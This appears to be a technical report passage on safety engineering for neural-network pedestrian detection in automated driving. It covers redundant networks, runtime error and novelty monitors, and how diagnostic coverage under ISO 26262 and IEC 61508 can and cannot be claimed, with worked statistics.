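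The researchers also tried to make the networks more independent by adding a training penalty that grows when one network assigns a high probability to the other's wrong answer. With a strong penalty, the correlation for letters fell below 0.3, but the average accuracy dropped from over 91 to about 72 per cent. By the formula, the coverage would rise from 26 to about 50 per cent. Yet the system would let through about twice as many errors, because the share of images on which both networks err would rise from about 6.5 to roughly 14 per cent. A weaker penalty was more useful and raised the accuracy of the combined answer by almost one percentage point from 93.5 per cent.

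Five networks tested on images of letters were each right about 91 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of at least three networks would be right on 99.4 per cent of the images, but the measured figure was 92 per cent. All five were wrong on 4 per cent of the images, compared with about six in a million if their errors were independent.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure for comparing such results called redundancy effectiveness, which is the share of the improvement expected under independent failures that voting achieves. The measure is meant for programs but can be adapted to these networks. The vote on letters achieved about an eighth of the expected improvement, although the published figures are too rounded to give a precise value. With five viewing angles, the majority was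 right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a typical single network and 90 per cent expected if the networks failed independently, so the vote achieved about half of the expected improvement.

Different viewpoints or sensors thus look like the most promising kind of diversity. A camera, a radar and a laser scanner differ much more than five views of the same digit, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings do not carry over directly to such combinations. The overlap could be much smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero, since heavy rain disturbs several kinds of sensor at once and a parked van can hide a child from all of them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that different sensor principles can often reduce the influence of common factors on performance but can't eliminate it.

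### Arguments from diversity

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished, is more favourable to redundant networks. It recommends combining redundancy with diversity and lists eight things developers can vary: teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensors, self-checking methods and kinds of AI technology. It also describes N-version programming for networks, in which independently trained models are "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases".

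Egawa and Mariani (2022) explain in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation of the draft, that this pattern is for cases where designers know neither a conventional back-up function nor safe limits for the output. Pedestrian recognition is arguably such a case, and also one where nobody has a simple way to check the voter's answer.

The list is a good guide to design, but the forms of diversity on it are not equally valuable. In the measurements above, separate training data helped somewhat and different viewpoints helped a lot, but a different architecture, which many engineers would try first, hardly helped. Different labelling rules could be worth more than their place on the list suggests, because they address a cause of error that separate data sets may share. TR 5469 assigns no diagnostic coverage to any of the eight forms. It notes that many diversity metrics exist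 but leaves open whether they are suitable for choosing the members of a robust group.

TR 5469 allows a team that relies on redundancy in its safety case to argue analytically that the redundant networks are free from common-cause failures. The argument should rest on verification and validation and use simulation to demonstrate that there are no such failures. Simulation is well suited to finding shared errors, because the team can generate thousands of pedestrians in dark coats at dusk and count how often both networks miss them. Demonstrating that there are no shared errors is much harder, because the simulator contains only the situations that someone thought of, and both networks may detect simulated pedestrians reliably but miss real ones.

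Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation on real data takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly, so redundancy does not save the intended effort. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli had similarly concluded that, for conventional programs, no experiment can justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

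Morikawa and Matsubara propose another approach, which does not use diagnostic coverage. ISO 26262 lets engineers treat a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as a safe fault, meaning one that needs no safety measures, unless their safety concept shows that it matters. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest treating simultaneous wrong outputs from three or more redundant networks in the same way. Each network would need a different model, different training data and a different team, or else different inputs. Each would also have its own mechanism to detect its faults and stop its output. They compare five safety concepts and rate this one the most expensive and difficult.

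The analogy depends on hardware faults being independent and rare. Morikawa and Matsubara make independence a condition and doubt that network errors are rare, and a simple calculation supports their doubt. Three processors that each fail once in ten million hours will practically never fail together by chance. If three networks each miss a pedestrian in 1 per cent of images and their errors are independent, all three will miss him in one image in a million. At twenty images a second, that is once every 14 hours on average with a pedestrian in view. If the three share 30 per cent of their errors, it happens once every 17 seconds on average. Many of these misses last for only one image, and the system can bridge them. But a pedestrian in a dark coat stays hard to see from one image to the next, so the misses that all three networks share are also the ones most likely to last.

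## Monitors of outputs, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

When all the redundant networks miss a man in a dark coat, their outputs agree, so comparing them does not reveal the error. An output monitor instead estimates whether a single network's prediction is trustworthy. One table row in ISO 26262, "monitored outputs", seems to fit such a monitor exactly and has a high diagnostic coverage rating.

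### The "monitored outputs" row

The IEC describes this technique as comparing a unit's outputs with independent inputs to check that the outputs stay within a tolerance in value and time. For example, a controller sends 5 volts to a brake valve, and a separate input reads the voltage on the line. A program then compares the reading with the command, which always supplies the correct value in this technique. If the line carries 0 volts, something between the command and the valve has failed. The comparison can also find signals that drift, arrive late or go to the wrong address.

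In the pedestrian detector, this technique would check that the brake controller receives the same list of boxes that the network produced. If the network outputs an empty list while a man is crossing the road, and the list arrives intact, no failure of the kind this row addresses has occurred. The status signals Microchip assigns to the row also concern only the state of the chip. The team can reasonably start from 99 per cent for the electronics that carry the boxes to the brakes, but the figure does not apply to whether the boxes are right.

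An alarm for low confidence or unfamiliar images is closer to on-line monitoring, which ISO 26262 rates as low diagnostic coverage (60 per cent), but that figure also refers to hardware failures.

### How the monitors work

Ferreira and colleagues distinguish internal monitors, which developers train as part of the network, from external monitors, which can be added to a finished network. A separate safety team can develop an external monitor, whereas any change to an internal monitor requires retraining the whole network.

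The simplest external monitor is a threshold on confidence. A classifier calculates a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Suppose the raw scores for "pedestrian" and "background" are 2 and 8. The confidence in "background" is then 99.8 per cent. Raw scores of −5 and 1 give the same confidence, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Low scores for both classes may mean that the image resembles neither, but converting the scores to a confidence discards this information. The energy score, a newer alternative, keeps it by using log Σ exp(z), where z is the raw score for each class. This is about 8 for the scores 2 and 8, and about 1 for −5 and 1.

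A confidence threshold on the bounding boxes does not help with missed pedestrians, because a pedestrian without a box has no confidence score to test. The threshold can even cause a miss by deleting a correct box with a low confidence score.

Other monitors measure how much the answer varies when the network changes slightly. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network, repeats the calculation and measures how far the results differ. An ensemble does the same with several separately trained networks. If ten runs put the probability of a pedestrian at the kerb at 0.9 five times and at 0.1 five times, the monitor raises an alarm. If all ten put it at 0.02, the monitor accepts that the kerb is empty, so it misses errors that all the networks share, just as a comparison does. Ten runs per image would mean 200 runs a second for the braking system. According to Ferreira and colleagues,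 methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for real-time use, and the approximations either still need too much computation or are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

A novelty monitor measures how far an input lies from the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, where

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the list of internal signals that the new image produces in the network, μ is their average over the training images of one class, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the signals vary together. For a single signal with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 is at a distance of 4. The monitor raises an alarm if the image is too far from every class.

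Another kind of novelty monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them. It usually restores unfamiliar images badly, so a large restoration error triggers the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues warn that two networks may learn different features from the same data. The autoencoder could therefore restore a foggy street well even though the pedestrian detector fails on it.

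Activation monitors record which neurons respond to the training images, or the range of values each neuron takes. Outside-the-Box, one such monitor, draws boxes around the recorded values and rejects any image whose values fall outside them. This needs little computation, but developers have to choose which layer of the network to monitor, and Ferreira and colleagues find no agreed guidance for this choice.

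Finally, a team can train a second network to predict the first one's errors, using labelled cases that the first got right or wrong. This method targets wrong predictions directly, but a good pedestrian detector makes few errors for the second network to learn from.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished, includes a variant in which a simpler second network learns from the main network's outputs. It allows monitors that use AI, provided developers consider how independent they are of the component they monitor. It also gives four points for developers to consider:

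- which faults of the AI technology the monitor detects
- how these faults become visible at run time
- how different monitors perform in benchmarks
- which intervention gets around the fault and its possible hazards after an alarm

The braking team would probably struggle most with the second point. Fog makes the whole image unusual, but a dark coat at dusk adds only a few dark pixels to an image that already has many.

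TR 5469 warns that classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". Images far from the training data can cause this, as can small disturbances to familiar images. ISO and IEC therefore call for careful calibration, so that outputs with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. But calibration does not guarantee coverage. A network that gives every output a confidence of 99 per cent and is wrong in 1 per cent of cases is perfectly calibrated, yet no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers.

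### From detection scores to coverage

For wrong predictions, the coverage of a monitor is

DC = hazardous wrong predictions flagged in time / all hazardous wrong predictions,

with the threshold fixed before the test. Machine-learning researchers call the share of errors that a monitor flags its recall or true positive rate, but they usually count all errors, whether hazardous or not.

Suppose a network processes a million images and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. The monitor flags 90 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the correct ones:

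| Network's output | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| All | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor's recall is 90 per cent, which looks like a medium rating. At twenty images a second, the million images represent just under 14 hours of driving. The monitor misses an error every 50 seconds on average and raises a false alarm about once a second, so only 15 per cent of its alarms are correct.

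The coverage can still be much lower than 90 per cent. As Ferreira and colleagues point out, some errors, such as mistaking a tree for a street lamp, do not affect what the vehicle does. If only 500 of the 10,000 errors are failures to detect a pedestrian in the car's path, and the monitor flags 300 of those, coverage is 60 per cent. If 50 of the 300 alarms come after the 300 milliseconds that the braking function can tolerate, coverage falls to 50 per cent.

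Many benchmarks report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead of recall at one threshold. The curve plots the share of errors flagged against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct output, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Two monitors with the same area can have very different coverage. Suppose monitor M gives nine tenths of the errors higher scores than any correct output, but scores the remaining tenth no differently from correct outputs. Monitor N scores every error somewhere within the range of the top tenth of correct outputs, spread evenly. Both have an area of 0.95:

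| Permitted false-alarm rate | Errors flagged by M | Errors flagged by N |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.1% | 10% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 100% |

M is far better if the car can tolerate only a few false alarms. But a team that needs 99 per cent coverage would have to accept false alarms on 90 per cent of correct outputs with M, compared with 9.9 per cent with N.

If the scores of errors and correct outputs follow two normal distributions of equal width, a monitor with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 must raise false alarms on 50 per cent of correct outputs to reach 99 per cent coverage of errors. Reaching the same coverage with 1 per cent false alarms would require an area of about 0.9995.

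Some studies give the share of errors a monitor flags when it accepts 95 per cent of correct outputs. This figure is closer to diagnostic coverage because it fixes the false-alarm rate. But in the braking system, a 5 per cent rate means about one false alarm a second, so the team would need the share flagged at a much lower false-alarm rate.

The word "coverage" can also mislead, because in a risk-coverage curve it means the share of inputs that the system accepts. Risk is the error rate among those inputs. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) uses such a curve to connect a network's performance with safety requirements. In the example above, this coverage is 94.15 per cent and the risk is about 0.1 per cent. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have 100 per cent coverage in this sense but a diagnostic coverage of zero.

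### Unfamiliar images and actual errors

Researchers often test how well a monitor separates familiar from unfamiliar images, because it is easy to mix two data sets and count how many images from the second the monitor rejects. But the network makes errors on some familiar images and handles some unfamiliar ones well.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much this matters. They paired each of three standard sets of small images with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new kinds of objects, three contained the familiar images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained images manipulated to make the network misclassify them. Testing each pairing with two network architectures gave 54 scenarios.

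They first simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. For new kinds of objects, where every answer is wrong by definition, it caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the network's errors. The errors it missed were on familiar images. The results for altered and manipulated images were worse. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images perfectly would therefore usually still fall well short of a high rating.

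The published accuracies of one network also allow a calculation of what such a detector would achieve on brightened images. The network is right on 93.7 per cent of the original images. If half of the test images are originals and half are brightened, the results are these:

| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy on brightened images | Errors the perfect detector flags | Correct answers it rejects |
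|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 46% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 37% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 29% |

The detector makes no mistakes about which images are unfamiliar, but its coverage rises from 76 to 91 per cent because the tester made the images brighter. Coverage depends even more on the share of images that are brightened. If only one in a hundred were brightened, by a factor of 3, the detector would flag about 7 per cent of the errors. To get a coverage figure, a braking team would therefore have to know how often unfamiliar scenes occur on the road and how badly the network handles them.

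Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The monitors ranked differently on unfamiliar images than on actual errors, so a team relying on the usual benchmarks might choose the wrong one. For example, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of actual errors but did not stand out in the test with unfamiliar images.

In a further experiment, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught an average of 75 per cent of the errors over the 54 scenarios, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Setting up the monitor without the training images that the network had misclassified raised the average to 77 per cent. For one network, this excluded only 127 of 50,000 images. The average would be enough for a low rating, but the results vary so widely that the average is a poor prediction for any particular application.

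Most of the other monitors in the comparison need a threshold. Guérin and colleagues used the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances the share of errors caught against the share of alarms that are correct. They left open how developers should choose a threshold in practice, before they know the errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) studies that choice. Like Guérin and colleagues, it considers a monitor good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, regardless of how familiar the input is.

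### Comparisons on other tasks

Ferreira and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that monitors using the network's confidence have shown promise in detecting new objects, altered images and deliberate attacks, but seem to perform worse at detecting the network's actual errors. They also report that testing a component by itself can give more optimistic results than testing the complete system in simulation, where some safety violations first appear.

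Some results are much better. The survey describes a neural network that controlled an aircraft taxiing on a runway, with four different monitors checking the network. On the experimental data, the monitoring system prevented every case in which the network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. This is 100 per cent coverage of one narrow hazard, with a clearly defined failure and an obvious safe reaction, braking.

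The survey describes three measures for complete systems. Safety gain is the hazard that a monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability loss is the useful operation that the monitor prevents. If hazard is measured as the number of hazardous errors, and the monitor causes none itself, coverage is the safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to aircraft that land using a camera. It compares monitors for conditions outside the intended operating range, for unfamiliar images and for the network's errors. On corrupted images, the monitor for unfamiliar images gave a large safety gain, while the monitor for errors was less effective. In another experiment, the monitor for errors gave a safety gain similar to that of the others but reduced availability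 much less. Combining the monitors gave almost the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they detected largely different errors, but the combination also rejected more images.

The braking team could follow the order the paper recommends, first rejecting clearly unfamiliar images and then looking for likely errors among the rest. The team would have to measure the coverage of the combination, because gains that were nearly additive in one application might not be in another.

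The differences between tasks can be large even for a single monitor. *ReAP* (2026) compares seven monitors on three tasks with real robots. Its scores include balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that a monitor catches and the share of successes that it accepts. Random alarms would score 0.5. Four of the seven monitors scored as follows:

| Monitor | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes |
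|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| LogpZO | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| ReAP | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

FIPER ties for the best score on the cube-picking task but is barely better than chance on the cloth-folding task. A committee rating it would therefore have to specify the task as well as the technique. A balanced accuracy of 0.90 is compatible with any coverage between 80 and 100 per cent, so it is not equivalent to 90 per cent coverage.

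The running times also varied widely. One part of ReAP took about 10 milliseconds, while a monitor called Diff-DAgger took 776 milliseconds. If Diff-DAgger took that long in the car, it would get no credit for a braking function that tolerates a fault for only 300 milliseconds.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) comes closer to supporting a coverage claim. It evaluates monitors for a driving model that produces written reasoning with each planned path, and checks whether the two are consistent. People labelled the paths as safe or unsafe, so the evaluation can measure how many of the unsafe paths each monitor flags and how many of its alarms are correct. It also compares the time per verdict with the model's rate of ten plans a second.

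### When the network improves

A monitor's coverage also depends on the network it is paired with. Henriksson found that the performance of novelty detectors changed as the network was trained. This is plausible because many of these detectors use the network's internal signals, which training changes. But training can also change the performance of a monitor that has its own sensor and no connection to the network's internals.

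Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, demonstrated this with a car in the driving simulator CARLA. A neural network controlled the car and learned by trial and error. The researchers saved five versions, C1 to C5, during training. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout the experiment, was a conventional program that used a laser scanner the controller did not use. It tracked objects over two consecutive measurements, estimated their relative speed and triggered emergency braking if the car came too close to one.

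Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic conditions and four random variations. The traffic conditions were normal traffic, twice the pedestrians, twice the vehicles, and twice as many of both. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the trip with the monitor, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard. They defined coverage as the share of crashes that the monitor prevented, so an alarm counted only if the car stopped in time.

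The results for two of the traffic conditions, with crashes per kilometre, are these:

| Version | Normal traffic: crashes without monitor | Coverage | Crashes with monitor | Twice the vehicles: crashes without monitor | Coverage | Crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
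| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

C5 was by far the best driver but had the lowest coverage, which fell to 54 per cent with twice the pedestrians. With twice the vehicles, C5 crashed 26 per cent less often than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18 per cent more often when both did. Under all four conditions, the car with C5 and the monitor was less safe than the car with C2 and the monitor, although it was still safer than the car with C1.

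A team that measured coverage with C2 and assumed it still applied to C5 would have expected an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four conditions. The measured rate was 0.174, so the estimate would have been 39 per cent too low.

The monitor never made any version less safe, partly because in this set-up it could not cause crashes, for example by braking so hard that another car hit the vehicle from behind. Its false alarms also had no effect. With C5 and twice as many vehicles, it raised false alarms in 0.8 per cent of the simulation steps, about once every 12 seconds.

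Terrosi and colleagues don't expect their numbers to apply to real cars. Without the monitor, even C5 crashed about once every three and a half kilometres in normal traffic, and all five versions come from one training process. They present the study as proof that the effect exists, but don't claim it is common. Its existence is enough to undermine a safety argument that simply assumes coverage stays constant or a better network makes a safer car.

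### Why one table value is not enough

The monitor in this experiment would have a single row in a coverage table, but its coverage ranged from 54 to 76 per cent. Coverage again varied with the mix of errors, which training can change, as dusk can. Suppose a network makes 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of the easy errors and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Its coverage is then 74 per cent, and it misses 26 errors.

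Further training removes 60 of the easy errors, because easy situations are common in the training data. If the hard errors stay at 20, coverage falls to 50 per cent, but the car is safer because only 20 errors get through. If training also adds ten hard errors, the network makes 50 errors, half as many as before, but the monitor catches only 21. The other 29 get through, and the car is less safe than before the training. The team therefore has to look at coverage and the error rate together, since coverage can fall even when the car becomes safer.

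A fixed rating works best for a technique that detects every relevant kind of failure about equally well. Some memory tests, for example, aim to detect all stuck cells and all cells that disturb each other, so a change in the mix of these faults should have little effect on their coverage. The monitors in this section detect some kinds of error better than others.

A team could address this by measuring coverage again for each release. If it measures both the network's error rate and the share of errors that the monitor misses on that release, their product is the rate of hazardous errors that get through. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network. They add that this is much more work than assessing each separately, which safety engineers often advocate.

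The monitor may also need to change. An activation monitor holds recordings of the old network's internal signals, so the team has to record the new network's signals before it can measure anything. Guérin and colleagues note that even an ideal monitor would probably differ from network to network, because different networks get different images wrong. For the same reason, the team can't test the new combination with saved errors from the old network.

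Coverage is also harder to measure on a more accurate network, because there are fewer errors on which to test the monitor. If a network gets 10,000 out of a million labelled images wrong and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those errors, the 95 per cent margin of error on the coverage is about 0.6 percentage points. If a later release gets only 100 of the same images wrong and the monitor still catches 90 per cent, the margin grows to about 6 points. The team would need 100 million labelled images to get back to the original precision.

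## Claiming coverage for a technique the tables do not list

The technique tables in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 have no row for an alarm for unfamiliar images, but the braking team does not have to match the alarm to a listed technique. Both standards describe their tables as "not exhaustive" and allow other techniques if evidence supports the claimed coverage.

### What the permission covers

With this permission, the argument for carrying ratings over no longer needs its first premise, that the monitor is an instance of a listed technique. The permission doesn't settle whether a wrong prediction is the kind of failure the tables rate. The metrics for which ISO (2018) provides its tables still count only random hardware failures. The IEC (1999) notes, in the final draft of the standard's first edition, that people sometimes assume other definitions of diagnostic coverage and that these do not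 apply. The share of overlooked pedestrians that a monitor catches is arguably coverage under one of those other definitions. The team can measure this share and use it in its safety case, but should keep it out of the hardware worksheet.

Permission to claim coverage for an unlisted technique is useful for hardware failures, but the team must still address the faults on the IEC's list. In its 1999 draft, the IEC also requires fault insertion testing at every SIL if the required coverage is 90 per cent or more, and recommends it if the required coverage is lower.

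ISO 26262 also accepts analytical arguments, which work best for a narrow check. If a check rejects any distance that jumps by more than 1.2 metres between two images, the team can show from the program that the check catches every such jump. But the team still needs data to find out how many of the network's dangerous errors take this form.

The claim also needs data for the network's error rate. ISO 26262 accepts three sources for the failure rate of a hardware part: recognised industry data, field returns with a confidence level of at least 70 per cent, and expert judgement against criteria fixed beforehand. The handbooks it names cover electronic parts, so they don't give the rate at which a network misses pedestrians. If there is too little evidence for a part's failure rate, the team may compensate with safety mechanisms alone, provided their coverage of that part reaches the target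 for the single-point fault metric, which is 99 per cent for ASIL D. If this rule were applied to a network by analogy, an unknown error rate would be a reason to require higher coverage from the monitor.

### How many errors a claim needs

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, weight each of a network's errors by how likely the input is to occur in use. They equate the resulting sum with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. The same weights give a definition of coverage for wrong predictions:

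DC = Σ w(x) e(x) d(x) / Σ w(x) e(x)

Here w(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, e(x) is 1 if the network makes a hazardous error on x and 0 otherwise, and d(x) is 1 if the monitor detects that error in time. Nobody can add this up over all possible images, so the team has to estimate it from a sample.

Suppose the team collects n independent hazardous errors, drawn as they occur in use, and the monitor detects all of them. If the true coverage were c, the probability of this result would be cⁿ. The team can claim a coverage of at least c with 95 per cent confidence if

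cⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln c.

For 60 per cent coverage, six errors are enough, because 0.6⁶ is 0.047. If the monitor misses one error, the team has to add the probability of exactly one miss, and the condition becomes

cⁿ + n(1 − c)cⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

The hours in this table assume one hazardous error per 10,000 hours, as in the earlier example:

| Coverage to show | Errors needed if the monitor misses none | Hours of driving | Errors needed if it misses one | Hours of driving |
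|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 60,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 90% | 29 | 290,000 | 46 | 460,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 2,990,000 | 473 | 4,730,000 |

The IEC (2000) uses nearly the same calculation to judge existing software by its operating history, in an informative annex to Part 7 of IEC 61508. To show that a program fails on at most a fraction p of demands, a developer needs n ≥ −ln α / p demands without a failure, where α is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. If p is 1 per cent, n is 300. For a monitor, each hazardous error by the network is a demand.

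A monitor needs true coverage well above 99 per cent to be likely to pass this test. If its coverage is exactly 99 per cent, it has only a 5 per cent chance of detecting all 299 errors. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent.

The team should also decide before testing how many errors to use. Suppose it plans for 299, but the monitor misses one and the team carries on to 473. A monitor with 99 per cent coverage can now pass with either no misses in 299 errors or one in 473, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to 7.6 per cent. The result therefore no longer has 95 per cent confidence.

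A lower confidence level would reduce the number of errors the test needs. The IEC requires at least 70 per cent for field data that support a hardware failure analysis, and at that level 120 detected errors would be enough to claim 99 per cent coverage. But a monitor that only just had 99 per cent coverage would then pass almost a third of the time, so the test would be a weak basis for a number that the rest of the safety argument depends on.

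A hundred test cars that each drive 2,000 hours a year would need about 15 years to collect 299 errors. They would collect 29 in about 17 months and six in less than four months. The earlier fleet of a million customer cars would produce 299 errors in three days. Developers can use such a fleet before they trust the system by running the system in what *CUBICS* (2026) calls shadow mode, in which the learned component processes real data but has no safety-relevant effect on the car. The errors are then hard to find, because three million hours at twenty images a second make 216 billion images, and somebody has to identify the few hundred hazardous errors among them without relying on the monitor.

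Measuring coverage also takes at least as much driving as testing the network and monitor together. If the monitor misses no hazardous errors in three million hours, the team has shown directly, with the same 95 per cent confidence, that it misses at most one per million hours. The IEC also lists three million hours of operation without a failure for SIL 1 in continuous mode. A separate coverage figure mainly helps the team decide whether to improve the network or the monitor.

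### When the calculation fails

The IEC formula applies only if the test inputs have the same distribution as those in use, the runs are independent, and there is an adequate way to detect failures. Anyone who relies on operating history must also have the identical software version and a similar pattern of use. The braking team would find each of these conditions hard to meet.

Hazardous errors tend to cluster. The monitor will probably respond similarly to all forty wrong images from a two-second miss. If it flags three hundred wrong images of only ten pedestrians, they may be little better as evidence than ten independent errors, which support a claim of 74 per cent instead of 99. Fog can also cause related errors in many cars on the same evening. In one of its examples, the IEC estimates that only one run of a program in a hundred meets the conditions, which reduces 7.5 million runs to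 75,000. The team could likewise count one error per pedestrian, and perhaps one per place and evening.

The network and the monitor must also stay the same, because retraining the network can change the coverage of an unchanged monitor. If the team releases an update every three months, its hundred test cars collect about five errors per version. Even if the monitor detects all five, they support a claim of only 55 per cent coverage. The team can save time by storing recordings and running each new version on them. It needs the complete recordings because the new network will make different errors from the old one. This works for detection in recorded images, but a recording cannot show how the car would have moved if the new version had been driving. If the team adjusts the monitor's threshold after studying a missed error, it needs a fresh sample for the final test.

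Changes in operating conditions are easier to handle if the team keeps a separate figure for each situation. *CUBICS* proposes this for the performance of learned components. It records how much evidence there is for each situation and states the remaining uncertainty, so engineers can see where they know too little. If the car later drives more at dusk, they can recalculate the average with new weights.

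Showing coverage separately for each situation requires a larger sample. To show 90 per cent coverage in each of five situations, with 95 per cent confidence that all five claims are true, the team needs 44 detected errors per situation, or 220 in total. Rare situations take longest. If only 2 per cent of the errors happen in rain at dusk, the cars will make about 2,200 errors before 44 have happened in those conditions, which takes 22 million hours.

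Unreliable labels may do the most damage, because they can make a poor monitor look good. If the team finds errors only by reviewing the monitor's alarms, it will never see an error that the monitor missed, and the measured coverage will always be 100 per cent. Human labellers can cause a milder form of this bias. Suppose a network makes 1,000 errors and the monitor catches 900. The labellers recognise all 900 but only 20 of the 100 that the monitor missed, because what the monitor misses, such as a dark coat at dusk, can be hard for people to see too. The measured coverage is then 900 out of 920, or 97.8 per cent, while the true coverage is 90 per cent. Labellers can find some of the missing errors by checking later images, since a man who is invisible at 40 metres may be obvious at 15. Even so, Bensalem and colleagues point out that different people may label the same image differently,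 and that no amount of training removes the resulting error.

### Errors outside the sampled conditions

The calculation allows for rare kinds of error only if they could have turned up in the sample. Suppose the test cars drive from April to October and the monitor detects 99 per cent of the errors in those months. If a tenth of the year's errors happen in winter snow and the monitor catches none of them, coverage over the whole year is 89.1 per cent. Collecting ten times as many errors from April to October would make the estimate more precise but leave it just as wrong for winter. The same problem arises with a country the test cars never visited, or a vehicle that came onto the market after the test.

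A coverage claim therefore has to state the conditions under which the sample was collected, such as the places, seasons, speeds and software version. Synthetic errors can fill some gaps, but they include only errors that somebody thought of. According to the IEC, seeded programming errors give usable results only if they reflect the statistical distribution of real ones.

The team could instead restrict the claim to a defined operating domain and have the car detect when it leaves that domain. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a perception monitor this way, assuming that another monitor detects exits from the domain and that the samples cover the domain well. A safety case would need evidence for both assumptions, and the evidence for the exit monitor has to come from outside the domain. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based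 Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, likewise conclude that having data from outside the operational domain is important for designing monitors rigorously.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety argument templates for autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl. In these templates, developers can record such doubts as "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A defeater can support the opposite of the claim or only weaken the support for it. If the claim is that the monitor misses nobody, a missed pedestrian is a defeater of the first kind, and tests that covered too few situations are one of the second. The developer then has to answer each defeater with further claims and evidence.

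Bloomfield and colleagues regard combining these doubts with statistical confidence as a research question, and expect the judgement to be qualitative in many cases. Still, if the team thinks there is a one in ten chance that its sample does not represent normal driving, it can hardly be more than 90 per cent confident in the coverage figure, however many errors it collects.

### Published figures for monitors

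Published evaluations of monitors often use measures other than diagnostic coverage. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), a monitor for a traffic-sign classifier raised an alarm on 4.58 per cent of images, and the classifier was wrong on 54.54 per cent of those, which is the monitor's precision. Flagged errors therefore made up 2.5 per cent of all images, but the coverage also depends on the total number of errors. If the classifier was wrong on 3 per cent of all images, the coverage would be 83 per cent, and if it was wrong on 5 per cent, 50 per cent.

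For aircraft that land using a camera, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* gives enough information to estimate coverage. On ordinary test images, the hazard score was 0.202 without a monitor. Two monitors, one for conditions outside the operating range and one for unfamiliar images, reduced it to 0.127. If the score is proportional to the number of hazardous errors, the coverage is about 37 per cent. A measurement on a stated test set supports a claim better than resemblance to a table row does, but this result is well short of a low rating. The two monitors had an availability cost of 0.275.

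*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete quantified safety concept for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. The design uses only cameras as sensors and has three modules with two channels each. The system accepts a result only if all three modules agree, and otherwise goes to a safe state. Peleska and colleagues calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they consider acceptable for SIL 3.

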